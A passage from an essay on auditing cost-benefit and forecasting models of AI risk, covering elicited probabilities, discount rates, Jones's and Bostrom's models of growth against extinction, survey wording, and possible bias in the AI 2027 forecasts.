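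Such estimates would still add something to current practice. Most companies test whether a model has reached a dangerous level of capability and apply safeguards if it has. Murray and colleagues object that this doesn't measure risk, so nobody can tell how much the safeguards reduce it or whether they are enough.

### Whether elicited numbers are worth having

A sceptic could accept all these checks and still call the numbers worthless, because experts on AI catastrophe never learn whether their estimates were right, and asking more of them doesn't help if none of them knows. Their estimates can also differ widely, as when those of Carlsmith's reviewers spanned six orders of magnitude.

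Lifland replied to titotal that nobody can avoid taking a position. That applies here too, since a company that releases a model has already judged the risk acceptable. If the company writes down a probability for each step, with a range and reasons, others can find the step they dispute. Without numbers, two people who both call a risk "serious" may not discover that one means 1% and the other 30%. Murray and colleagues make this argument for publishing their results, but they advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

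Eliciting judgements in a disciplined way also removes some avoidable errors. Having experts first answer privately stops them from copying a senior colleague, and discussion can reveal that two experts have understood a question differently. Simple consistency checks would have caught the expert estimate that fell below the baseline. These steps improve the score for rigour, but they can't supply missing evidence, and a panel that follows them can still converge on a wrong answer.

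Validation is harder, but sometimes possible. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the Forecasting Research Institute compared people's predictions with the result of a randomized trial of whether AI helps with laboratory work, and examined how accuracy related to their views on the risk of an epidemic. The samples were small, so the measured differences between groups of forecasters are imprecise. Accuracy about laboratory skills gives an auditor some basis besides job titles for weighting the experts, but it doesn't establish that their epidemic estimates are right, because many other steps lie between better laboratory skills and an epidemic.

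An elicited number can also be useful when its value is unreliable. The Dutch figure of 0.4 to 0.5 cases was a poor guide to how many children would fall ill. But when de Jong and colleagues worked through the assumptions behind it, they found that discovering a biological mechanism linking magnetic fields to leukaemia would strengthen four of the five most troublesome assumptions.

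## Changing the value judgements inside the models

Better evidence about magnetic fields could settle how many children fall ill near power lines, but not how much a government should spend to protect each child. Cost-benefit models of AI contain both factual inputs and value judgements. The chance that AI kills everyone is an uncertain fact, and research could narrow the range of credible estimates. How much the welfare of people born in 2200 should count is a value judgement, and people who agree on every fact may still disagree about it.

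Monte Carlo simulation suits uncertain facts, because the spread of its outputs shows the uncertainty in the result, but it works badly for value choices. Suppose half the public wants AI development to pause for a century for the sake of future generations, and the other half wants no pause. A simulation that samples equally from these two views recommends a 50-year pause on average. That might be a tolerable political compromise, but it doesn't estimate anything, and neither half believes it is right. The modeller should instead report a separate result for each set of values. Someone torn between two moral views can still weigh them, but a modeller shouldn't do that for readers without telling them.

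This gives a more precise meaning to the rule "do the right sums", which is about modelling the right question. Saltelli and colleagues warn against what the Dutch call "lampposting", after the drunk who looks for his keys under a street lamp because the light is better there. Refining a model's growth rate is lampposting if the answer depends on whether future people count. An auditor can still vary a value choice along with everything else to see how much it matters, as the seventh rule requires, so long as the headline result doesn't average over the different choices.

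### The discount rate in the Stern Review

The Stern Review, a 2006 report on climate economics for the British government, recommended strong and early action. Its result depended heavily on the discount rate, which converts future costs into present ones. Economists usually build the rate from three parts:

r = ρ + η × g.

Here g is the growth rate of consumption, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. The pure rate of time preference, ρ, is the rate at which future welfare is discounted only because it is in the future. Stern set ρ at 0.1%, η at 1 and g at 1.3%, which gives a discount rate of 1.4%. According to *Debating Climate Economics* (2019), traditional climate models used much higher rates.

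| Discount rate | Present value of $1 trillion of damage in 100 years | In 200 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | $249 billion | $62 billion |
| 3% | $52 billion | $2.7 billion |

The discount rate changes the present value of the damage by a factor of about 5 over one century and 23 over two. The economist William Nordhaus complained that the review's "radical revision arises because of an extreme assumption about discounting". Quiggin (2006), in *Sensitivity analysis*, agreed that time preference was the crucial parameter. He explained that a value near zero allows only for the chance that nobody will be around to benefit. Even this value judgement therefore includes a factual assumption, since a rate of 0.1% a year implies about a 10% chance of extinction per century.

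In *Sensitivity analysis didn't help* (2010), Andrea Saltelli and Béatrice d'Hombres audited the dispute and faulted both sides. As Saltelli and colleagues summarize it, neither Stern nor his opponents had done a rigorous sensitivity analysis. Both took highly uncertain numbers such as discount rates at face value and extended a cost-benefit analysis over two centuries, so they appeared to be using models to project "pre-established normative stances". *When All Models Are Wrong*, in Issues in Science and Technology, also objects to calculating GDP losses 200 years ahead, because many small uncertainties multiply into a huge one.

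The criticism of the time span is fair, but calling the discount rate "highly uncertain" conflates an empirical uncertainty with an ethical disagreement. Research could improve the estimate of g, but it cannot show that ρ is 0.1% rather than 1.5%. A better analysis would have given a separate range of results for each ethical position, with each range reflecting the uncertainty about growth and climate.

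### Growth against the risk of extinction

The economist Charles Jones applies the same tools to AI. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks what risk of extinction is worth taking for faster growth. He measures well-being with a standard utility function of consumption, c:

u(c) = ū + c^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ), or ū + log c when γ = 1.

Death has a utility of zero, and the constant ū makes being alive better than being dead. Risk aversion, γ, is the same quantity as η in the discount rate. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, so utility can grow without limit. When γ is above 1, utility can never exceed ū, so even infinite consumption adds only a finite amount.

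In his first model, AI makes consumption grow at a rate g of 10% a year, and each year of using it carries a chance δ of killing everyone. Society should keep going until

v(c) = g / δ,

where v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. For an average American today it is about 6, because a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and yearly consumption is about $40,000. If δ is 1%, g/δ is 10, so society should use the AI until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten years' consumption.

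With γ at 1, society stops after 40 years. People are then 55 times richer if they survive, but there is a 33% chance that they don't. With γ at 2, the value of life rises much faster with wealth, so society stops after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk of not surviving. With γ at 3, society stops after about two and a half years, and the risk is 2%.

If δ is 2%, g/δ is only 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so society should never start, whichever of the three values of γ it holds. The choice of γ matters enormously when the annual risk is below 1.67% but makes no difference above that threshold, where evidence about the risk is all that anyone needs. Jones describes his two risk figures as "completely made up", so the model can't show whether the actual risk is above or below that threshold.

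Economists can partly measure γ from how people insure and invest, but whether a government should use people's attitudes to money to decide when to risk everyone's lives is a moral question. A given γ does not always favour caution. Stern's η of 1 keeps the discount rate low and so supports strong action on climate change, but the same value in Jones's model supports accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction.

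### What longer lives do to the acceptable risk

In Jones's second model, society faces the risk of extinction once, when it adopts the AI. Without AI, consumption grows 2% a year and life expectancy is 100 years. The table shows the highest risk worth taking.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and a 200-year life expectancy | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and a 200-year life expectancy |
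|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

The 7.1% for infinite consumption is so low because utility has a ceiling. With γ at 2, the ceiling is 7 and an average American is at 6. Jumping to the ceiling would justify a risk of one-seventh, or 14%, if the alternative were to stay at 6 forever. But ordinary growth would eventually deliver much of the same gain, which halves the justified risk.

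The value of longer lives has no such ceiling in this model. Jones discounts the future at 1% a year plus the death rate. Halving the death rate from 1% to 0.5% lowers the total from 2% to 1.5%, which makes the future a third more valuable. That alone justifies a risk of 25%, which is why the figures for γ of 2 and 3 are so close once lives get longer. Whether AI would double lifespans is a factual question, but how much the answer matters depends on γ. Doubling lifespans multiplies the acceptable risk by 14 when γ is 3, but by only 1.6 when γ is close to 1.

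Discounting the future less can raise or lower the acceptable risk. When Jones lowered the discount rate by about one and a half percentage points, with γ at 2 and infinite consumption, the acceptable risk fell from 7.1% to 3.1% if lifespans stayed the same, because society had more future to lose. If lifespans doubled, it rose from 30% to 91%. Much of that rise comes from people not yet born. The model keeps the birth rate fixed, so longer lives make the population grow faster forever. In a simpler version with a fixed number of births each year and no discounting, Jones gets 50%.

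He also points out that the model makes a value judgement most readers would miss. It treats the certain death of a tenth of humanity as equal to a 10% chance that everyone dies, because each person's risk of dying is the same in both cases. Many people think extinction is worse and would accept less risk than the table shows.

The model has no option to wait until AI is safer. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, adds pauses to it, and also finds that growth without AI weakens the case for taking large risks. In August 2025 Houlden corrected the code for the pauses, which had been returning local optima. With the corrected code, a pause is optimal in some cases.

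### How much to spend on safety

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI is coming and asks what making it safer is worth. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. He compares this with Covid-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

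Jones's baseline assumes a 1% risk of extinction, realized after a decade, and gives no weight to future generations. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. Varying the other inputs one at a time gives between 5.9%, if spending could remove only a fifth of the risk, and 23.2%, if the risk is 2%. Jones also drew five inputs at random 10 million times. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP across the draws. It was at least 1% in 65% of them and zero in a third.

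He treats future generations as a separate case, which is the right way to handle a value choice. Including one future generation the same size as the present one raises the baseline from 15.8% to 29.5%, and the average over random draws from 8.1% to 18.4%.

All these percentages are doubtful, at least in the March 2025 draft. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP, or about $134,000 per person. In the model, this lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth only $33,000 per person, so a selfish person would refuse to pay. The cause seems to be mismatched units, since the equations include ten years of spending when calculating the reduction in risk but in effect subtract only one year of lost consumption.

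The next table recalculates the result with all ten years of lost consumption included.

| Case | Draft's recommendation, % of GDP a year | With ten years' cost |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, 1% risk | 15.8 | 0 |
| 2% risk | 23.2 | 0 |
| 1% risk, one future generation counts | 29.5 | about 5 |
| 5% risk | not given | about 8 |

The recommendation drops to zero in every selfish case that Jones lists. By a rough calculation, only about 15% of his random draws would justify any spending, compared with 67% in the draft. When the risk is 1%, whether to spend at all now depends on the value choice. It also depends on the size of the risk, because a selfish society should start spending once the risk passes about 2.4%. Jones chose 1% to be conservative, and he cites a survey of AI researchers whose median was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. His headline conclusion, that spending at least 1% of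 GDP a year is usually justified, could therefore still be right, but only with a higher risk than his baseline or some concern for people not yet born.

Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that standard cost-benefit analysis already supports much more spending on preventing catastrophes. They prefer this analysis to arguments from the far future, which would also justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today. They think a democratic government can't base its policy on such arguments.

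### Whose lives count in the timing of superintelligence

Two papers by the philosopher Nick Bostrom show how much a recommendation can depend on who is counted. Bostrom (2003) counted everyone who might ever live, and on that view cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) counts only people who already exist, and mostly favours speed.

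The 2026 argument starts from the fact that everyone now alive will otherwise die. Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. He gives the average person 40 more years without it. With it, medicine might hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone, an immediate launch increases life expectancy when

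(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, when x is below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%. Bostrom's table calls these limits "acceptable" risk, although the calculation covers nothing but life expectancy.

His later models add the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. Suppose their work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, while each year of waiting leads to the deaths of about one in 40 existing people. The harms and benefits of waiting longer balance when the risk has fallen to about 19%, so a society that starts at 50% should wait 9.4 years.

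The table shows the best delay for three starting risks at this pace of safety work. The first four rows come from Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and each adds one assumption to the row above. The last two rows, which are not from the paper, apply the same pace of safety work to a society that counts all generations equally. For such a society, a delay matters only if something else destroys humanity's future in the meantime or if the future starts later.

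| Who and what counts | 5% risk | 20% risk | 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing people, all years equal | none | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Adding a 3% discount rate | none | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Adding a life twice as good afterwards | none | none | 6.7 years |
| Adding diminishing value of extra years | none | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |
| All generations, with a 0.1% yearly risk from other causes | 16 years | 29 years | 38 years |
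| All generations, with no other risk | about 150 years | about 160 years | about 170 years |

Value choices that concern only existing people move the date by a few years at most, while counting future generations moves it by decades or more. The last two rows also differ greatly from each other, and that difference comes from a factual assumption. The 0.1% is the yearly chance of some other existential catastrophe that superintelligence would have prevented, and it matches the rate Stern allows for extinction. Someone who thinks this risk is higher should want a shorter delay, even for the sake of future generations.

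Bostrom leaves the analysis for all generations to future work and says that the existing-people view is not his overall position. He suggests moving quickly towards superintelligence and then perhaps pausing for months or a few years before fully deploying it, when researchers can test the real system.

### The replies from each side

In the discussion of the 2026 paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit objected that existing people want their children to be happy and the world not to end, as well as long and pleasant lives for themselves. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours delay while concern for elderly parents favours speed, so the two roughly cancel. He conceded that a wish for the world not to end would need separate analysis. Nothing in the model offsets such a wish, so a strong one could lengthen the optimal delay even if unborn people are given no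 weight.

Häggström also raises consent in *Full speed ahead!*. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a thousand-year life, and he wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone takes such a gamble. Bostrom's surgery analogy supports him, since a surgeon also needs the patient's consent. Bostrom replies that analysing a patient's options doesn't settle who should decide. Another commenter, habryka, complained that the choice of whom to count determines the answer in advance, and that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have risked humanity's survival for tiny chances of immortality.

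About 170,000 people die every day, so delay also has victims, and a policy that ignores them also reflects a value judgement. Bostrom points out that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who might live in the future. One commenter cited a study in which people did not rate human extinction as uniquely bad when asked in the plainest way. Habryka replied that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any, and planning for nuclear waste and climate change suggests that governments do care somewhat.

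*The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions* argues that people who defend delay by adding up future welfare are relying on more than utilitarianism. A strict utilitarian would also count the welfare of any conscious AI systems that replaced humanity. If those systems flourished, much of the expected loss would disappear, weakening the case for delay. The case would stand if they had no experiences and grow stronger if they suffered.

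### Definitions and conditions that move a headline

That argument shows how much a risk estimate depends on what counts as a catastrophe. Bostrom (2003) defined an existential risk as one that would destroy intelligent life originating on Earth or drastically and permanently limit its potential. Carlsmith's chain of premises ends with humanity permanently losing power, whether or not anyone dies, while the catastrophe in Jones's models is that everyone dies. If half of all AI takeovers left people alive, counting only extinction would reduce Carlsmith's original estimate from 5% to 2.5%.

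An auditor should check that a probability and the model that uses it refer to the same event. The survey medians of 5% and 10% that Jones cites covered "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so they are too broad for a model in which the catastrophe kills everyone. In Bostrom's 2026 model, a takeover that left people alive and healthy for centuries would count as a success. A probability of extinction would also exclude the outcomes worse than death that some of Bostrom's critics fear, such as permanent servitude.

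Katja Grace and colleagues conducted that survey in 2023 and published it as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The 10% came from a question only about disasters caused by people's inability to control AI, while the 5% came from a question about AI disasters of any cause. A narrower event can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it. Mentioning a specific cause probably made the danger easier to imagine.

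The survey's wording had an even larger effect on dates. When the researchers asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, the combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047. When they asked the same about every occupation, the date was 2116. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the dates should be close, but they are 69 years apart. Averaging them to about 2081 would represent neither set of answers. A journalist could truthfully report either date as the experts' forecast of full automation, so the number has to be reported with the exact question.

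Conditions attached to a forecast can do the same. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project decided to forecast on the condition that nobody slows AI development. This is sensible for informing a decision about whether to slow it, because an unconditional forecast would turn out wrong if people heeded its warning. But the resulting date is not a prediction of when the milestone will arrive. Suppose the forecast gives a 50% chance by the end of 2028, and there is a 30% chance that governments or companies slow development enough to prevent it by then. The overall chance is 0.7 × 50%, or 35%, so the median without the condition is later than 2028. Comparing the group's August dates with its earlier ones therefore requires working out how much of the change came from the new condition.

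## Whether assumptions were chosen to reach the conclusion

Readers can allow for a published condition such as "if nobody slows AI development", but it is harder for them to find out why forecasters chose one growth rate over another. Saltelli wants auditors to examine the interests and power relationships behind a model, and suspects that cheating is easier with computer code than with real samples. An honest modeller and a dishonest one can publish identical files, so evidence about whether assumptions were chosen to reach the conclusion has to come from the model's history.

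### Evidence that the conclusion came first

| Record | Suspicious sign | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts | The headline appears before the model that supports it | The modeller built the model to test a hunch |
| Code history | Input ranges narrow after a first run gives a vague result | Better data arrived |
| Order of inputs and results | The modeller saw the output, then revised an input | The output exposed a typing error |
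| Unreported variants | Several versions ran and only the most convenient one appeared | The others had bugs |
| Funding and advocacy | The modeller or sponsor gains from one answer | People study what they already think matters |

Saltelli, Puy and Di Fiore (2024), in *Mathematical models*, describe narrowing input ranges as a known temptation. Practitioners who find their results too uncertain to use may go back and "adjust" the uncertainty in the inputs.

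Each sign has an innocent explanation, so an auditor rarely gets proof of intent. Deliberate selection means using an input while knowing that another is more credible, and a private message or a discarded run could reveal it. Unnoticed bias leaves less evidence. It can arise when modellers look for mistakes after a surprising result but not after an expected one. In one experiment, people were almost 20% more likely to detect coding errors when the errors led to unexpected results.

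The missing subtraction in the *AI 2027* code fits this pattern, because it brought the date closer to a year the forecasters already thought likely. But they also missed a bug in the scenario's published graph that made their case look weaker, and ordinary carelessness explains both errors.

### Ten choices and one date

Bias can also enter a model without any error, because modellers make many choices that have more than one defensible answer. Statisticians call this the garden of forking paths. Lo Piano and colleagues recommend running the model with every combination of defensible choices and comparing the results.

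Suppose a model that estimates the number of years until coding is automated involves ten choices. Each has two reasonable options, one that multiplies the estimate by 1.1 and one that divides it by 1.1. Choosing the longer option five times and the shorter option five times gives an estimate of five years. Always choosing the longer option gives 13 years, and always choosing the shorter one gives just under two, although switching any single choice changes the estimate by only about a fifth.

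A slight lean in a modeller's choices is almost impossible to detect from a single model. Six shorter options and four longer ones give 4.1 years, but a modeller who made each choice by coin toss would pick at least six shorter options 38% of the time. To distinguish a lean from luck, an auditor would have to compare many modellers.

In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke, Wuttke and colleagues (2022) asked 73 teams of social scientists to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The teams had the same data, but no two reached the same set of results, and their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

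Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, finds this less alarming than it sounds. The data contained six measures of support, in areas from pensions to housing, and at least two measures of immigration, so the teams were really testing several hypotheses. AI forecasts have the same problem when one model predicts an Automated Coder and another predicts 99% automation of research.

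*Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) examined whether the researchers' opinions steered their choices. The organizers had asked participants about immigration policy before they began, and the paper grouped 71 of the teams, which had produced 1,253 estimates, by their answers. The raw averages barely differed, at 0.014 for teams that favoured immigration and −0.019 for teams that opposed it. After adjustment for academic discipline and other characteristics, the gap grew to 0.085, equivalent to a move from the 16th percentile of estimates to the 63rd. Five design choices accounted for about two-thirds of the adjusted gap. Other participants, who scored the designs without knowing whose they were, gave lower scores to the designs of both groups than to those of moderate teams.

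The original study found no such effect, but its analysis held the design choices constant. Borjas and Breznau argue that opinions influence results through those choices, so holding them constant removes that influence from the analysis. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, reply that the new result depends on three questionable decisions. One, they say, was a coding error that effectively dropped 80 estimates from four teams that contradicted the hypothesis, and correcting it makes the effect statistically insignificant. In *A lack of robustness in robustness checking*, Borjas and Breznau call the claim of a coding error false and see no reason to change their conclusions.

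This dispute leaves the effect of opinions too uncertain to apply to AI forecasting. The spread of results is much better established, and it should make an auditor doubt any single set of modelling choices, whatever the modeller believes.

### The order of events behind *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo says the group set the scenario in 2027 because that was his median date at the time. He had reached it from general arguments about training AI agents and a crude early version of what became the gaps method. The published timelines model came later and, together with new evidence, moved his median to 2028. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* quotes a comment that it was too late by then to rewrite the scenario, "so we just published it anyway". The group disclosed in the website's first footnote that the forecasters' medians were somewhat later than the scenario's date.

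The headline came before the finished model. But the group let the model push its own forecast to 2028 and published the FutureSearch forecasters' median of 2032 beside it. Someone rigging a model to support 2027 would be unlikely to do either. Kokotajlo adds that the group would have rewritten the scenario if the model had made 2027 look implausible. That was a weak test, because a model with such wide ranges will rarely rule out any year in the near future.

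In 2025 Lifland said he had tried not to fit the inputs to his existing beliefs but had probably done so to some extent. He was also unsure whether to add a prominent warning that many inputs were guesses, partly because he feared readers would then dismiss the model as useless. He wondered whether this was motivated reasoning. Even if it was not, the decision about the warning involved persuasion, which the first rule of sensitivity auditing covers.

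Saltelli and colleagues compare some models to chameleons because they are presented as predictions until they are criticized, and then as mere studies of "what if". *AI 2027* was described in a somewhat similar way. Lifland acknowledges that Alexander and others sometimes cited the length of the supporting research as a reason to take the scenario seriously. In response to criticism, the commenter habryka described the timelines model as little more than a rough sanity check, which Kokotajlo thought undersold it. Different people made these statements, so they don't show that anyone changed the description as a tactic, but a reader who heard only about the length of the research would have trusted the model too much.

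### What the August 2026 disclosure establishes

In August 2026, the AI Futures forecasters wrote that they might have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views when they chose inputs. They said they had done their best not to look at results first. The one exception they named was that Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift calculation before he set his own uplift inputs.

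The exception shows an auditor where to look. The auditor could rerun Lifland's forecast without the uplift method, or with Halstead's uplift inputs, and see how far the date moves. His median had moved by only about half a year since April, which is consistent with both a well-founded view and inputs tuned to match an old forecast.

The disclosure doesn't establish that the other inputs were free of influence. The forecasters had published the first version of the model eight months earlier, so they would have known that a shorter doubling time gives an earlier date. They also knew their own April forecasts. It is mildly reassuring that Halstead had no earlier forecast in the series to defend and that his median fell between the other two, but he was working alongside people whose views he might have absorbed.

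The forecasters also use their own judgement to adjust the model's output, and they publish the adjustments. With Halstead's inputs, the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. Lifland again moved his dates later, while Kokotajlo moved his one month earlier.

Readers can undo these changes if they disagree, and the changes don't all favour early dates. They could still be a way of returning to a prior view, since Halstead might not have trimmed the 70% if the model had given 50%. He could address this by writing down, before the next run, how much he will allow for unknown errors.

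An auditor should record that the group also publishes proposals for regulating AI. But people who expect dangerous AI soon have good reason to propose regulation, so the forecast may have led to the proposals.

### The same questions for sceptics

Froolow may have had a motive for choosing the average that produced the 1.6% estimate. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* was a contest entry, and using the geometric mean instead of the ordinary mean was enough to put its result below 3%, which the funder would have counted as a major change of mind. In the comments, Froolow agreed that there was a reasonable argument for the ordinary mean and pointed to footnotes that made it. One reader still thought the essay had vastly exaggerated the case for the geometric mean. An auditor would ask which average Froolow calculated first.

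Critics can also make a model look worthless by inflating its uncertainty, so the same test applies to *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. Each of titotal's six curves has some rationale, so they fairly show that there was little data. But they would be a poor reason to ignore early dates, because anyone can widen a range by adding curves.

He declines to offer a model of his own because it would probably be shaky too. Yet he is confident that a software intelligence explosion won't happen. He gives no probability or list of inputs for that belief, so nobody can audit it as he audited the forecasters, who took the greater risk by publishing something specific enough to be wrong.

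Sceptical forecasts can also rest on extreme inputs. In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, Kokotajlo describes a forecast in which Ted Sanders of OpenAI put the median cost of running transformative AI eight to ten orders of magnitude above that of GPT-4, which Kokotajlo thought was far too high. Kokotajlo is a rival forecaster, so an auditor should read Sanders's reasoning before accepting that judgment. Sanders's job at OpenAI doesn't show whether he chose the figure to reach his conclusion, since an AI company could gain from playing down the danger or from playing up the technology.

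### Whether governments should use the numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) object to governments acting on forecasts of AI catastrophe, though not to academics or companies making them. They argue that when a state restricts people, for instance by limiting the open release of AI models, it owes them a justification that doesn't rest on beliefs reasonable people can reject.

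They consider three ways to justify a probability. Insurers use past cases, and their estimates of car accidents might vary by 20% depending on the data they choose, but no past event closely resembles extinction caused by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by using physics to extrapolate from thousands of small impacts, but there is no comparable theory for AI. That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero.

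They argue that a track record also can't show whom to trust. Two forecasters could both know the true probability of every event, but one might never report a probability below ε, here 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, their forecasts differ on only a fraction ε of questions. Under a logarithmic scoring rule, the average difference in score is of order ε², so detecting it takes about 1/ε⁴ forecasts, or 100 million. Under the Brier score, another common rule, it takes about 1/ε⁶, or a trillion.

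These huge numbers come from mixing rare events with everyday ones. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events whose true chance is one in a million. Almost certainly none will happen, but if the 1% forecasts were right, there would be only a 5% chance of that. A test on rare events would therefore reveal gross exaggeration fairly quickly. It would not show that skill at forecasting other rare events implies skill at forecasting AI extinction, and that part of the argument is much harder to answer.

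Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons to expect inflated estimates. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to study it. Logarithmic scoring imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives zero probability to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to answer high. Narayanan and Kapoor leave out possible underestimates because they think the burden of proof falls on those who want restrictions. They are open about this, but it is a value judgement about who should bear the consequences of a mistake, and it determined which biases they looked for.

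They then say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and promise to argue this in a later essay. A reader objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident about which policies raise it. The reader also asked why policies should have to help if the risk is negligible but not if it is high.

Their objection applies mainly to estimates such as Carlsmith's. They accept forecasts of AI milestones if the milestone is meaningful, because forecasters can build a track record on them. More than 1,300 forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but the question defines parity by exam performance. *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024) argues that probabilities for rare and unique events are useful for policy too. Hickman works for Metaculus and discloses this.

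titotal's advice to choose plans that are robust to extreme uncertainty seems to avoid the dispute. The *AI 2027* forecasters agree with it but find it hard to apply without numbers. An equal chance of human-level AI in each of the next 1,000 years puts 1% on the coming decade, while giving even a little weight to the expectations of AI companies' staff puts much more on it. *The practical value of flawed models* doubts that robust plans for governing AI exist, or that they would be good plans if they did.

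A commenter on the forecasters' response suggests a formal version of titotal's advice, in which a decision-maker finds the worst expected result of each action across all credible sets of probabilities, then chooses the action for which that result is least bad. Suppose a disaster would cost 1,000 units, and a safety rule costing 10 would prevent it. If credible probabilities run from 0.1% to 10%, the expected loss without the rule could be as high as 100, so the decision-maker would adopt the rule. If they run only up to 0.5%, the expected loss is at most 5, and the decision-maker would reject it. The decision depends on the top of the range, so an auditor would have to ask who set it and whether they already had a preferred action in mind.

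The forecasters argue that modelling plus "vibes" is better than vibes alone. Modelling does have one important advantage, which is that it lets people find errors such as a missing subtraction. But equations also make a guess seem more authoritative. Narayanan and Kapoor describe experts turning vague fears into precise numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her probability of doom was only 15%.

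### Safeguards in a small field

The easiest safeguard is to fix the inputs before anyone sees a result. Saltelli and colleagues discuss a proposal to register modelling studies in advance, including what would count as a successful prediction and when the modeller may recalibrate. Registration works only if the outcome is known soon enough to check the prediction, so it suits a forecast for 2028 better than Carlsmith's for 2070. The AI Futures forecasters could each send their inputs to a colleague who runs the model and withholds the results until everyone has submitted. They would still know whether changing each input makes the forecast date earlier or later, so this method would work best for new inputs and new forecasters.

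Using rival teams requires a tightly defined question, as Engzell's objection shows, and people willing to compete. titotal entered "Slopworld" in the AI Futures Project's contest for alternative scenarios, but said it wasn't a forecast. Kwa built a competing model but kept the core of the original. A more demanding exercise would give the same data and milestone to people who expect automated coding soon and to people who don't, and would publish every version they run.

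Published reviews help if readers can see what each reviewer examined. Many people commented on drafts of *AI 2027*, but Lifland says almost none of them looked at the timelines write-up, which received about 5% as much effort as the scenario. His team asked a few FutureSearch forecasters to review the write-up, but they mainly estimated inputs, and FutureSearch then became a co-author. None of the reviewers raised titotal's criticisms. Epoch set a better precedent by publishing Greenblatt's critical review of GATE.

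Open code made titotal's audit possible, but it includes only what the modellers save. In 2025 Lifland apologized for updating the model on the website without announcing it. titotal also noticed that the code seemed to start each simulation from the current date, so the same inputs might give a different answer the next day. A dated log of every run, with its inputs and a reason for each change, would address both problems and reveal discarded variants. Keeping one takes little work, but outsiders can't verify that it is complete.

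Lo Piano and colleagues would open the audit to journalists, whistleblowers and members of the public whom the decision affects. Few of them could check a growth equation, but they could ask why a model counts only extinction as a catastrophe, or who would bear the losses from a pause. Developers of open AI models could contest the costs that a restriction puts on them. Whistleblowers could help check one technical input, coding uplift, because much of the evidence on it comes from AI companies' surveys of their own staff.

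Independent auditors are much harder to find among specialists, because specialists rely on one another's work. Kokotajlo set his uplift doubling time partly by deferring to Lifland and Greenblatt, and he also drew on a private estimate from Greenblatt, who reviewed GATE. Kwa works for METR, which produced the time-horizon data. None of this implies dishonesty, but reviewers could all miss an error they share.

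Critics of official statistics can often get help from a national statistical office. Saltelli and colleagues ask which institution could do the same for mathematical models, perhaps a regulator or a technology assessment office like the one the United States used to have, and admit they can't answer. Until such an institution exists, a funder with no stake in the result could hire two modellers from other fields, such as epidemiology, who lean in opposite directions on AI. Both would run the same tests and publish everything. They would need someone who works on AI risk to explain what the inputs mean, and their report should name that person.
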